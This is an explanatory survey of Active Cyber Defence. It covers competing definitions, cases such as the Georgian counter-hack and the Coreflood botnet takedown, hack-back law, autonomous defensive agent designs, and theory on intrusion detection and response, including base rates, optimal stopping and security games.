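# Active Cyber Defence and Machine-Learning Agents as Security Tools

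## What Active Cyber Defence means

Active Cyber Defence means finding, blocking or disrupting attacks on computer systems, or deceiving the attackers, instead of relying only on fixed barriers such as passwords and encryption. The measures range from disconnecting one infected laptop from an office network to taking over the servers criminals use to control millions of hijacked machines. The US Defense Department wrote the term into its strategy in 2011, but people who use it still disagree about how far it extends. Some take it as a euphemism for counter-attack, while the British government uses it for a group of largely automated services against everyday online crime.

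Defenders began using machine learning because there are more attacks than people can handle, and some move too fast for people to stop. Some machine-learning tools only flag suspicious activity, while others also choose a response and carry it out. Letting a tool respond requires much more trust, because attackers can study the software and change their methods to defeat it.

### How an intrusion unfolds

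An intrusion takes several steps, and most of them give a defender a chance to interfere. *Active Cyber Defense*, by Denning and Strawser, describes a case in Georgia where the defenders used nearly every chance. A hacker based in Russia planted malware (software built to do harm) on Georgian news sites, on pages with headlines about NATO visits and agreements with the United States. Officials who opened those pages infected their computers, and the malware reached 300 to 400 machines in key government agencies. It searched them for documents containing words such as "NATO" and "CIA" and sent what it found to a drop server, a machine on the internet where the hacker could collect the files.

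The campaign came to light after an anti-virus program flagged a file on a government computer in March 2011. Security staff call such a warning an alert, and an alert triggered by harmless activity a false positive. This alert was real, and the Georgians blocked connections to the drop server, which kept the malware from sending back stolen data even where it was still running. They also cleaned the infected computers and news sites. The hacker then sent an email that seemed to come from the president's office, with the malware attached as a PDF. In response, the investigators deliberately let him infect one computer, and left on it an archive named "Georgian-NATO Agreement" that contained their own spyware. He downloaded the archive and set off the spyware, which began sending pictures of him from his webcam to the Georgian government. The government later published the pictures, and the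 investigators found instructions in Russian from a handler among his files.

That malware spread through the news its victims read, but in other intrusions the attacker begins with one machine or account and moves towards more valuable ones, which is called lateral movement. Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence*, give a typical order: the malware surveys its surroundings, secures a lasting foothold, contacts a command-and-control server for orders from its owner, moves laterally, and finally copies out data or does some other damage. Breakout time is the interval between the first compromise and the move to a second machine or account. A defender who isolates the machine or locks the account within that interval contains the intrusion to that machine or account. In a large organisation, the security operations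 centre does this job as the team that watches alerts and handles incidents.

Knowing about an attack does not stop it. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian attackers released HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), engineers had analysed and named it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

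### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense (2011), in its *Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*, described Active Cyber Defence as its "synchronized, real-time capability to discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities". The department would use sensors, software and intelligence to stop malicious activity at "network speed", before it could do harm, and would keep searching for intruders who had got past the network boundary. The definition concerns the department's own networks, then more than 15,000, and does not mention striking back. Because it covers vulnerabilities as well as threats, it is broad enough to include finding an unpatched server that no attacker has touched.

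Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted a sharper distinction between active and passive defence. She and her colleague Bradley Strawser adapted the American military's definition of active air and missile defence, replacing "air and missile" with "cyber". Under their definition, active measures are direct actions "to destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness of cyber threats", and all other protective measures are passive. The test is whether a measure acts against a specific threat. Encryption is passive because it makes a file's contents unreadable but doesn't stop a thief from stealing the file. A login page that rejects wrong passwords is also passive, but locking the account after three failures adds an active element, because it stops a particular intruder from getting in that way. A firewall rule that permanently closes an unused port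 (a numbered entrance for network traffic) is passive, but if a program detects hostile traffic and rewrites the rule to block it, the firewall becomes part of an active defence.

In *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense*, Denning (2013) uses the analogy to distinguish active defence from hacking back, which means breaking into the attacker's computers. Many active measures are ordinary and widely deployed. The analogy does not fit every case. Denning and Strawser class a system that only detects intrusions and raises an alert as passive, whereas detection is central to the Defense Department's version of active defence. The military text they start from lists deception among passive measures, yet they count decoy systems as active, reasoning that a decoy draws a missile, or an intruder, away from its target. Their distinction works better as a scale than as a strict division,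 and they often use it that way, calling one mechanism "more active" than another.

The British programme was a response to a different problem, the large number of unsophisticated attacks. The Chancellor announced it on 1 November 2016, and *Active Cyber Defence* (Levy, 2016) explained it the same day. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, a public-facing part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. His stated aim was to tackle, "in a relatively automated way", a significant proportion of the attacks that hit the UK. He stressed automation because automated measures scale. He said the programme would not affect the most carefully targeted attacks, at least at first, but would reduce the number of simpler ones so that skilled defenders had time for the targeted ones.

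The measures were correspondingly simple. One would change how carriers route internet traffic so that outsiders could not easily divert it. Another would spread the use of DMARC, a standard that helps mail systems recognise messages with a forged sender. A contractor would look for phishing sites, which imitate trusted organisations to collect passwords and money, and ask the hosting companies to remove them. A filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would stop public-sector staff reaching sites known to be harmful. Government departments would try the measures first, as what Levy called a "guinea pig", before anyone asked private companies to follow.

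A fair part of the programme is passive by Denning and Strawser's test. Its Web Check service looks for weaknesses in public-sector websites before anyone attacks them. "Active" here describes the government's conduct more than the technique. Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *UK Active Cyber Defence*, quote the centre's explanation that the word "means getting off our backside and doing something", and they read it as a turn away from leaving security to the market. Levy's original list had ended with a promise to discourage adversaries "in ways that only GCHQ can do", a phrase he admitted was a euphemism. Stevens and colleagues report that by 2019 the firm official position was that Britain has offensive capabilities but that they form no part of the Active Cyber Defence programme.

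### From one's own network to the attacker's machines

In practice, the label matters less than two distinctions that Denning and Strawser draw. The first is whether a measure's effects stay inside the defender's own network. The second is whether the owners of any other affected networks have agreed to it.

The form of active cyber defence with the shortest reach is hunting and containment within an organisation's own network. Hunting means searching for intruders that no alert has revealed, and containment means stopping them from spreading. Organisations can generally do both on their own authority. The drawbacks affect their own people, who may lose access to an isolated server or object that a blocked connection infringes their freedom to communicate. Denning and Strawser also object that a purely internal defence does nothing for anyone else, and that an organisation that doesn't share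 what it knows about an attack leaves others exposed to the same attacker.

Decoys also sit on the defender's own systems, but they work by misleading the intruder. A honeypot is an isolated system that lures attackers in so that defenders can watch them. Staff have no reason to use it, so almost any activity on it is worth investigating. The Georgian archive began as this kind of decoy, but it became more than that when the spyware inside it ran on the hacker's computer.

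The next group of measures works on other people's networks with their consent. Victims of a flood of junk traffic ask upstream internet providers to drop it. Security companies share lists of hostile addresses, and anti-virus vendors send out descriptions of new malware that customers choose to install. The British takedown service is in this group because it can only ask hosting companies to act. It had nonetheless removed nearly 140,000 phishing sites hosted in the UK by late 2018, according to Stevens and colleagues.

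The Coreflood case of April 2011 shows that defenders can act on computers without their owners' consent even when they don't hack into them. Coreflood was a botnet of more than two million infected computers, controlled through a few command-and-control servers and used to steal passwords and financial details. A federal court in Connecticut allowed a non-profit organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium, to replace the criminals' servers with its own. When an infected computer requested instructions, the new servers sent a command that stopped the malware. The malware restarted after every reboot, so the servers sent the command again each time. Internet providers then notified the owners, and Microsoft updated its removal tool so that they could delete the malware themselves. None of those owners had agreed to the stop command, so Denning and Strawser class that part of the operation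 as non-cooperative. They also note that a court had approved it and that any owner would presumably have preferred it to continued theft.

At the far end lies entry into the attacker's own machines, to gather evidence, block the attack or disable its source.

### Who may hack back

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and having suffered an attack is not generally a defence. Some American lawyers have argued that existing law already permits certain kinds of hacking back, but others dispute that reading. States give themselves wider powers. Stevens and colleagues explain that in Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ interfere with electronic equipment to protect national security and economic wellbeing, and to prevent or detect serious crime.

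The best-known attempt to extend such a right to private victims is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019. Neither version became law. The bill would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence against prosecution for entering the attacker's computer if they did so to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing activity against their own network, or observe the attacker's behaviour to improve their defences. The bill called these actions "active cyber defense measures", which did much to tie the term to hacking back. Victims would first have had to notify an FBI task force, explain how they planned to preserve evidence and avoid damaging bystanders' computers, and wait for an acknowledgement.

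A law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 lets the police and, in graver cases, the Self-Defense Forces enter and neutralise servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission. The law also lets the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack, but it gives private companies no right to hack back. It takes effect in stages, and the government planned for it to be fully in operation in 2027.

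*Active Cyber Defense* (Lachow, 2013) cites a survey in which 36 percent of 180 companies admitted to retaliatory hacking. The figure is old, and respondents may have understood the phrase differently, but it suggests that a ban alone does not stop companies from retaliating. Lachow argues more broadly that perimeter sensors cannot keep out sophisticated attackers, so defenders must engage them earlier. This is a good argument for hunting for attackers inside one's own network, but a weaker one for entering someone else's. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has published a more direct proposal to authorise private active defences and make defenders liable for any damage to third parties.

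Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, which matters because attackers usually work through machines they have already compromised. Those machines may belong to a hospital or a small business that knows nothing of the attack, and compensation paid afterwards would not keep the hospital's systems running in the meantime. Stevens and colleagues list further objections: a firm cannot control escalation once it has begun, the legal basis is uncertain in most countries, and a firm acting alone has little or no coordination with its own government. The American bill's notice to the FBI would have eased the last problem but done little about escalation, and the FBI's acknowledgement of the notice would not have verified that the victim had identified the right culprit.

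The Georgian case is about as favourable as such cases get. The hacker broke in first and stole the booby-trapped file himself, so bystanders were at little risk, and Denning and Strawser call him complicit in his own infection. Even so, a government carried out the operation, and the gain was evidence of who he was.

### Active and autonomous

A second, newer confusion arises because Active Cyber Defence shares the initials ACD with autonomous cyber defence, in which software chooses and carries out responses without a person approving each one. Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 specialists and officials and found that "autonomous cyber defence" meant markedly different things to different people, and that some definitions conflated it with Active Cyber Defence. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) uses separate abbreviations to distinguish automated from active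 cyber defence. It also excludes intrusion detection from automated defence because a detector makes no response.

Whether a defence is active is independent of whether it is autonomous. The Coreflood takedown was active but relied on lawyers and a judge. The British domain filter is active and automatic, but it mostly checks addresses against a list, which involves little choice. Full autonomy requires choosing among responses. Lohn and colleagues define agents as able to take many kinds of action anywhere in the network they defend but none outside it, which excludes hacking back. Researchers had paid much less attention to choosing responses than to detecting attacks. The review by Lohn and colleagues found five times as many applications to detection as to response.

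### The defensive agent

A defensive agent is software that observes a network, decides what to do and acts on it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents a detailed design made for a NATO research group. A reference architecture is a shared plan of parts and connections, meant here to let agents from different countries work together. The agent is designed for a single vehicle, ship or drone whose communications the enemy may be jamming. No central team can reach it, and any crew on board has neither the time nor the training to fight malware. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) adds that the response must be as fast as the equipment's own operation, and people cannot decide complex questions that quickly.

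The design uses a few terms that recur throughout the field. A percept is a piece of information that reaches the agent, such as a change to a file. The agent infers the state of its environment from its percepts, though this estimate is seldom complete or accurate. An action might be quarantining a suspicious program or planting a fake password file that raises an alarm when someone opens it. A plan is a sequence or branching set of actions meant to improve the state of the environment.

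The agent's work then runs in a loop. During sensing, the agent gathers readings from the protected system and from itself, and compares them with patterns it has learned to detect trouble. During planning, it searches a repertoire of responses and proposes one or more plans. A selection step weighs these against the agent's goals and the limits of the equipment, removes whatever does not suit the situation and adds precautions. During execution, the agent checks whether each action took place and, separately, whether it had the intended effect, since malware may find another connection after one is blocked. Where communications allow, the agent cooperates with other agents, a command centre or a human operator. Learning feeds the results back into all the other functions.

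Kott and colleagues illustrate the loop with an imagined attack. A technician connects infected maintenance equipment to a military vehicle, and malware crosses into the system that steers it. The malware probes for the battle management system, which handles orders and reports. An agent in the steering system detects the probing and alerts its counterparts elsewhere in the vehicle. The malware breaks into the battle management system, where a second agent detects that a configuration file has changed outside scheduled maintenance. By the time the malware tries to enter the radio system, a third agent has set the radio to refuse all changes without special authorisation. The agents then isolate their systems and start recovery.

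The designers wrote this story themselves, and in it every agent detects what it should and no false positive interferes. They said that, to their knowledge, no agent with these abilities existed, and they had not settled how agents would negotiate with one another or revise a joint plan halfway through. They also acknowledged that an agent, though allowed to delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, could break that computer or destroy important data. Kott and colleagues accept that risk because the alternative in battle may be death or destruction. A hospital or a bank would have to weigh the risk against its own circumstances. Theron and colleagues want the agent to have ways of backing off, such as calling on a human supervisor, switching to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroying itself.

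### The Turing Institute's roadmap

In 2020 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a roadmap on artificial intelligence for Active Cyber Defence, with guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The roadmap set the direction for civilian research in Britain. Dhir and colleagues, several of them from the institute, updated it a year later and asked, "is this realistic, or currently mostly hype?" The roadmap divided the work into three areas: network defence, which would monitor, protect and repair systems automatically; security planning, which would help people make decisions; and penetration testing, which would use AI agents to find weaknesses before real attackers did.

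Dhir and colleagues were hopeful but listed many difficulties. They put much of their hope in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Agents trained this way had already beaten people at board and video games, but learning to defend a network is harder. Records of real activity rarely mark reliably when an attack took place, and they can't show what would have happened had the defender acted differently, so researchers have to train agents in simulated networks. Unlike a chess opponent, an attacker need not follow rules or even behave consistently, and a strategy that works best against one attack may do badly against the next. Dhir and colleagues concluded that substantial progress would take years of sustained investment. Their institute was setting the research agenda, so this conclusion is to be expected, but the difficulties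 they list are real. In mid-2023, Lohn and colleagues had still found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

Three kinds of machine-learning software now do different parts of the agent's job. One kind, trained detectors, learns either from examples of malicious and harmless activity or from normal activity alone, flagging anything that departs from it (anomaly detection). These detectors raise alerts and leave the response to a person or another program.

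Reinforcement-learning responders choose actions such as isolating a machine or setting up a decoy. They learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what they observe, by playing many rounds against a simulated attacker, or red agent.

A language-model agent is a large language model, trained on a great deal of text, that uses tools such as log search or machine isolation to work on a task over many steps. It can read an alert, look up related records and explain a proposed response in ordinary language, without first training on the network it is defending.

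## What theory says about detecting and answering intrusions

A defensive agent has to judge whether an intrusion is under way and then decide how to respond. Mathematical results show limits on how well any software can make that judgement and provide rules for choosing a response. Many of these results predate current machine-learning tools but still apply to them.

### Why no detector is perfect

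In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly sort all other programs into viruses and non-viruses. In the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), he defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a detector, D, could. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program exits without infecting anything, so D is wrong. If D classifies it as not a virus, the program infects another file, so D is wrong again.

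Cohen extended the argument to detectors that watch what a program does instead of examining its code. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Because this depends on the text it receives, a behaviour monitor would have to judge that text by its appearance, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

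The proof rules out very little in practice, because it applies only to a detector that always gives an answer and never misses a virus or flags a harmless program. An office that lets its computers run only a short list of approved programs keeps out every virus that isn't already in one of them, though it also blocks a lot of harmless software. The proof also doesn't show how often a detector must fail. It relies on a program written around the detector itself, and a product that failed only on programs of that kind would be superb. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, sensibly concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well even though none can always work.

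Cohen's remarks about particular viruses matter more to a working defender. His sample virus marked each infected file with "1234567" at the top to avoid infecting it twice. A defender could refuse to run any file that began with those digits, and the attacker could then change the marker to "123456". Cohen concluded that defenders can detect any particular virus, but attackers can evade any particular detector.

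He was too optimistic about the defenders. David Chess and Steve White of IBM later proved that undetectable viruses exist, a result that 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) discusses alongside his. They describe a virus that replaces part of its own code as it spreads, so that any detector built for it must either miss some copies or flag programs that are not copies. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for other tasks, such as deciding whether a program contains behaviour that waits for a trigger.

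Since exact detection was impossible, Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some missed viruses. A monitor could report events that are rare in normal use once they passed a threshold. Cohen saw that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The defender can keep moving the threshold in response, and Cohen called this a "game". He also thought such monitoring could slow a virus even without detecting it, because a virus that stays below the threshold must infect fewer files.

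### The base-rate problem

Even a detector that rarely errs can be wrong in most of its alerts if attacks are rarer than its errors. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out what this means for computer security.

Let I stand for an event that belongs to an intrusion and A for an alert. Tests on known attacks give the detection rate, P(A | I), the probability of an alert given an intrusion. Tests on harmless activity give the false-positive rate, P(A | not I). An analyst looking at an alert needs a different number, P(I | A), the probability of an intrusion given the alert. Of all events, a share P(I) × P(A | I) are malicious and raise an alert, while a share P(not I) × P(A | not I) are harmless and raise one anyway. The probability that an alert is true is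 the malicious share divided by the total:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

If a network records 1,000,000 events a day and 20 of them are malicious, the base rate, P(I), is 1 in 50,000. A detector with a 99% detection rate catches 19.8 of the 20 on average. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. The analyst gets about 1,020 alerts a day, and only 1.9% of them are for malicious events.

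For half the alerts to be true, the false ones must also number 19.8 a day. Dividing 19.8 by 999,980 gives a false-positive rate of about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. This is fifty times lower than before and matches the base rate. When a detector catches nearly every attack, its false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate for an alert to be as likely true as false.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
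|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19.8 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 19.8 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |

Detecting more attacks does little to increase the share of alerts that are true. A perfect detection rate would add one true alert every five days. Axelsson calculated that with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers that share only from about 66% to 58%. He did not expect the problem to ease with time, because faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

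Axelsson's figures describe a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The least certain figure is how many false positives the officer will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. From these he judged that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

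The number of alerts matters as well as the share that are true. If software bundles every ten records into one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.001% produces one false alert a day, which anyone can check. Axelsson thought the officer would still learn to ignore the alarm, but he was guessing about psychology, and a small team with time to spare might well keep responding to it.

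The calculation also treats each event on its own, and defenders can do better by combining evidence. Suppose a second detector examines only the 1,020 alerts from the first. The base rate of intrusions among them is 1.9%, compared with 0.002% among all events. With a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the second detector would pass on about 20 true alerts and 10 false ones. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Both may flag the same harmless events, such as an administrator copying files at three in the morning, in which case the second detector removes far fewer false positives.

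When only a small share of alerts are true, it is hard to decide how to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is expensive, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes policies under which the defender waits before acting. How long the defender waits, and for what, depends on the cost of a wrong response.

### Choosing a response

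*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats response as a decision under uncertainty. The defender wants to stop attacks quickly and keep services running, but cannot be sure whether a surge in network activity comes from an intruder or customers. On Hammar's test network, the number of alerts rose and fell with the number of ordinary users.

The usual mathematical model of detecting and answering intrusions is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the defender cannot see the situation directly.

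The process's state is the true condition of the network, such as "compromised" or "not compromised". At each step the defender receives an observation, such as a count of alerts, whose probability depends on the state. The defender then takes an action, such as isolating a machine or doing nothing. Each combination of state and action has a cost, and the defender aims to minimise the expected total cost. Many papers instead use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Because the state is hidden, the defender keeps a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the observations and actions so far. A policy can therefore choose actions from the belief alone, since it contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the decision.

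Whether a defender should isolate a laptop depends on how likely they think it is to be compromised and how much harm each choice would do. Suppose isolating the laptop does 5 units of harm in lost work, whether or not it is compromised, while leaving it alone does 100 units if it is compromised and none otherwise. If the defender believes the laptop is compromised with probability b, leaving it alone does 100 × b units of harm on average. Isolation does less harm when 100 × b is greater than 5, so the defender should isolate the laptop when b exceeds 5%.

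Suppose the defender starts with a 1% belief that a laptop is compromised, and an alert arrives that is ten times as likely on a compromised laptop as on a clean one. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten. The new odds of 10 to 99 give a belief of about 9%, so the defender should isolate the laptop. A quieter attacker might cause an alert that is only four times as likely under attack. The odds would then rise to 4 to 99, a belief of just under 4%, and the laptop would stay connected. A second alert of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise the belief to 14%. The quieter attacker therefore gains time, which may be enough if the breakout time is short.

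With the same costs, a defender should not isolate a machine because of a single alert like those in the base-rate example. Each alert has a 1.9% probability of being true, so ignoring it costs 1.9 on average, while isolating the machine costs 5. A less costly action, such as reading the machine's logs, may still be worthwhile.

The 5% rule compares isolating now with never isolating. A real defender can also wait for another observation and isolate later, and this option can only raise the belief at which isolating immediately is the best choice. Calculating how much it rises requires considering every possible sequence of future observations and actions. Even a network of 30 machines, each either compromised or clean, has more than a billion possible states, and the belief assigns a probability to each one. Hammar notes that dynamic programming, the standard exact method, does not scale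 to networks of practical size unless the problem has special structure that reduces the computation.

### When to act

Optimal stopping, the branch of probability theory about choosing when to act, supplies such a structure. For example, someone selling a house may receive offers one at a time and have to decide which to accept. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) applied the theory to a network whose public gateway is open to both customers and attackers.

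In their model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step. The defender sees counts of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and either waits or takes the next defensive action in a fixed order. In their test network, the first action revokes users' security certificates, which recovers stolen accounts. The second blocks internet addresses that the intrusion detector has flagged. The last closes the gateway to everyone, which ends both the intrusion and the service. The defender receives a small reward for each step of uninterrupted service, a larger penalty for each step of intrusion, and a reward for taking a defensive action during an intrusion.

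Hammar and Stadler proved that when the defender has one action available, an optimal policy is to act as soon as the belief in an intrusion reaches a certain threshold. With several actions, each has its own threshold, and the thresholds never fall as the defender uses up its actions. For example, the defender might revoke certificates on modest suspicion but should then need at least as much evidence to close the gateway.

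The theorem matches common sense, but it also makes the best policy much easier to find. A search needs to find only one number for each action, rather than consider every possible way of turning beliefs into actions. A learning program can adjust those few numbers by playing simulated rounds.

The result for several actions requires the alerts to meet a statistical condition called total positivity of order 2. Roughly, more alerts must be stronger evidence of an intrusion. This is usually a reasonable assumption, but it would fail if an attacker switched off the logging on a compromised server, because an unusually low count would then be as suspicious as a high one.

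Even when the condition holds, the best policy is limited by the available evidence. Hammar and Stadler ran three scripted attackers on an emulated network, in which isolated software environments called containers stood in for separate machines. The novice guessed passwords and scanned noisily, producing alert counts clearly different from normal. The expert avoided guessing passwords and scanned more quietly, and its alert counts mostly overlapped with those from harmless traffic. Against the expert, a defender following the optimal thresholds would still update its belief only slightly at each step.

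All three attackers began at a random moment and then followed a fixed sequence of steps, without looking at what the defender was doing.

### An attacker who adapts

When the attacker chooses methods in response to the defence, the problem becomes a game in the mathematical sense, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose a company has two servers, one worth 10 and the other 5, and can monitor only one at a time. Monitoring a server always stops an attack on it. If the company always monitors the more valuable server, an attacker who notices this will attack the other, and the company will lose 5.

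Suppose instead that the company chooses at random each day which server to watch, picking the valuable one two-thirds of the time. An attack on that server succeeds one-third of the time, for an average loss of 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. An attack on the cheaper server succeeds two-thirds of the time, for an average loss of 5 × 2/3, which is also about 3.3. The attacker gains nothing by preferring one server to the other, even knowing the odds, as long as the day's choice stays secret.

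The proportions matter, because if the company tossed a fair coin, the attacker would go for the valuable server every time and the average loss would be 5, the same as under the fixed rule. The attacker's best mixture is to attack the valuable server only one-third of the time. When both sides use their best mixtures, neither can gain by changing alone, and game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

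Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. For the defender, it is the loss against an attacker who responds as effectively as possible, minus the loss at equilibrium. Always watching the valuable server has an exploitability of 5 − 3.3, or about 1.7, while watching it two-thirds of the time reduces that to zero. Researchers also use the term for a pair of strategies, meaning the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response to the other. This sum is zero only at an equilibrium.

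Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, turned their stopping problem into a game of this kind. The attacker now decides when to start and stop the intrusion. The defender has up to seven actions and sees only alerts, while the attacker sees the alerts, the true state and all the defender's past actions. Few real intruders know that much, but Hammar and Stadler assume it deliberately, because a defence that limits losses against a fully informed attacker will do at least as well against a less informed one.

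They proved that the game has an equilibrium, usually one in which the players act partly at random. Under the same condition on alerts as before, the defender still has a best response with thresholds against any given attacker. The attacker's best response also has thresholds, provided the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief rises and always acts when certain. The attacker waits while the defender is likely to act, starts when that likelihood is low, and stops if it rises too high. Randomness helps the defender for the reason Cohen had noticed decades earlier. If the defender always acted at a belief of exactly 30%, an attacker able to calculate that belief could stop just before it reached 30%.

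Hammar and Stadler computed the value of the game and found that the attacker did best when the defender put the probability of an intrusion near 25%, rather than at 50%, where the defender is least sure. They reason that a more suspicious defender may use up its actions, the last of which closes the gateway, before the attack begins.

They then let both sides learn by repeated play and compared the result with two fixed rules. One acted on any alert, and the other followed the recommendations of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned defence improved. Intrusions lasted about two 30-second steps on average against the learned defence and three against the Snort rule. The rule that acted on any alert allowed almost no intrusion, but only because it tended to shut the gateway before an attacker arrived.

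This is good evidence that fixed rules work less well when attackers can study them, although the attacker in the experiment adapted only its timing. Once inside, it ran commands drawn at random from a fixed list, and it could not turn off the logging or invent a method that was harder to detect.

Exploitability is also difficult to use as a test score because calculating it exactly requires the best possible attack, which nobody can compute in a large game. Hammar and Stadler used an approximate best response, as researchers generally do. An approximate attacker gains no more than a perfect one, so the measured figure can be too low. A score near zero means that the search found no profitable attack, but a better search might still find one. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, list limiting exploitability as one of three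 open problems for learned defensive agents, along with the huge numbers of network states and possible actions.

Games can also model deception. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*, modelled a user who may be a legitimate employee or a disguised attacker, facing a system that may be well defended or only look that way. Each side watches the other's actions and updates its belief about what it is facing. A sophisticated defence costs more, so a defender with a weak one gains if attackers mistake it for a strong one and act cautiously. In a case study based on a chemical plant, being disguised raised the attacker's payoff and lowered the defender's. The defender did best when neither side could hide anything, so in that example an organisation would prefer exposing intruders to a contest in which both sides deceive each other.

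### What the theorems assume

The results above are proven, so the dispute is about whether real networks meet their conditions. One condition is that the defender knows the costs. The 5% threshold for isolating a laptop is the cost of isolation, 5, divided by the cost of a compromise, 100. It would fall to 1% if a compromise cost 500, and rise to 50% if isolation cut off a hospital ward and cost 50. Few organisations could estimate these costs with any confidence. In the two-server game, a company that wrongly believed its servers were equally valuable would watch each half the time and lose 5 on average, as much as if it had not randomised.

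The theorems only partly depend on the attacker being rational. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the equilibrium strategy limits the defender's average loss whatever the attacker does. Watching the valuable server two-thirds of the time keeps the average loss to 3.3 against any attacker. The claim that the company can do no better does assume a rational attacker. If a clumsy attacker always went for the valuable server, the company could watch that server all the time and lose nothing.

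The zero-sum assumption is harder to justify. A thief may cause enormous damage by stealing records that sell for a small sum, and a spy may want to cause no damage at all. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the equilibrium no longer gives the defender this protection automatically, and the defender can't predict the attacker's choices without knowing what the attacker wants.

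The condition most likely to fail is that the defender has a correct model of the network and the attacker. To update a belief, the defender must know how often each kind of alert appears with and without an attack, and in the game it must also know the attacker's strategy. Errors in these rates compound. Suppose clean laptops raise an alert in 5% of steps and the defender expects compromised ones to do so in 50%, but the actual attacker triggers alerts in only 20%. Each step without an alert then lowers the defender's odds of an intrusion too much, and after ten in a row they are about 110 times too low. The defender can therefore be nearly certain that a compromised laptop is clean, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

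Unless stated otherwise, Hammar's models also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time. But networks change as people install new software and change their habits, and attackers change their methods. Dhir and colleagues add that the costs and the best policies may also shift as the two sides adapt to each other.

Some newer theory tries to do without a correct model. Hammar uses a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best response under whichever of its available models most closely fits its observations, even if all of those models are wrong. Learning may settle at such an equilibrium, but the defender may do worse there than it would with the right model. For example, a defender whose models don't include a quiet attacker may settle on a policy that misses one.

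Huang and Zhu distinguish three cases by how much the defender does not know. If it knows everything except which type of opponent it faces, it can simply update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If it does not know the payoffs, it has to learn them from the results of its own actions. If it does not know how the environment responds either, Huang and Zhu use reinforcement learning. In their example, the defender of a network of honeypots learns how long to keep an intruder occupied. Each case requires fewer assumptions than the last but more experience, which here means contact with attackers. A honeypot is a relatively safe place for that contact, but Huang and Zhu count among its drawbacks the risk that an intruder will break out of the decoys and into the real systems.

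## Detectors tested on recorded attacks

Researchers train and test detectors on recordings of past attacks, which is safer than using live intruders. Most of the published evidence for machine learning in intrusion detection comes from such tests.

### From raw records to an alert

A detector starts with whatever the protected systems record. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) lists network traffic, event logs, hardware readings and operating-system activity among the possible sources. Learning algorithms need numbers, so software first converts the records into measurements called features. For network traffic, it often groups packets into flows, one for each exchange between two machines, and measures how long each flow lasted and how many bytes went each way.

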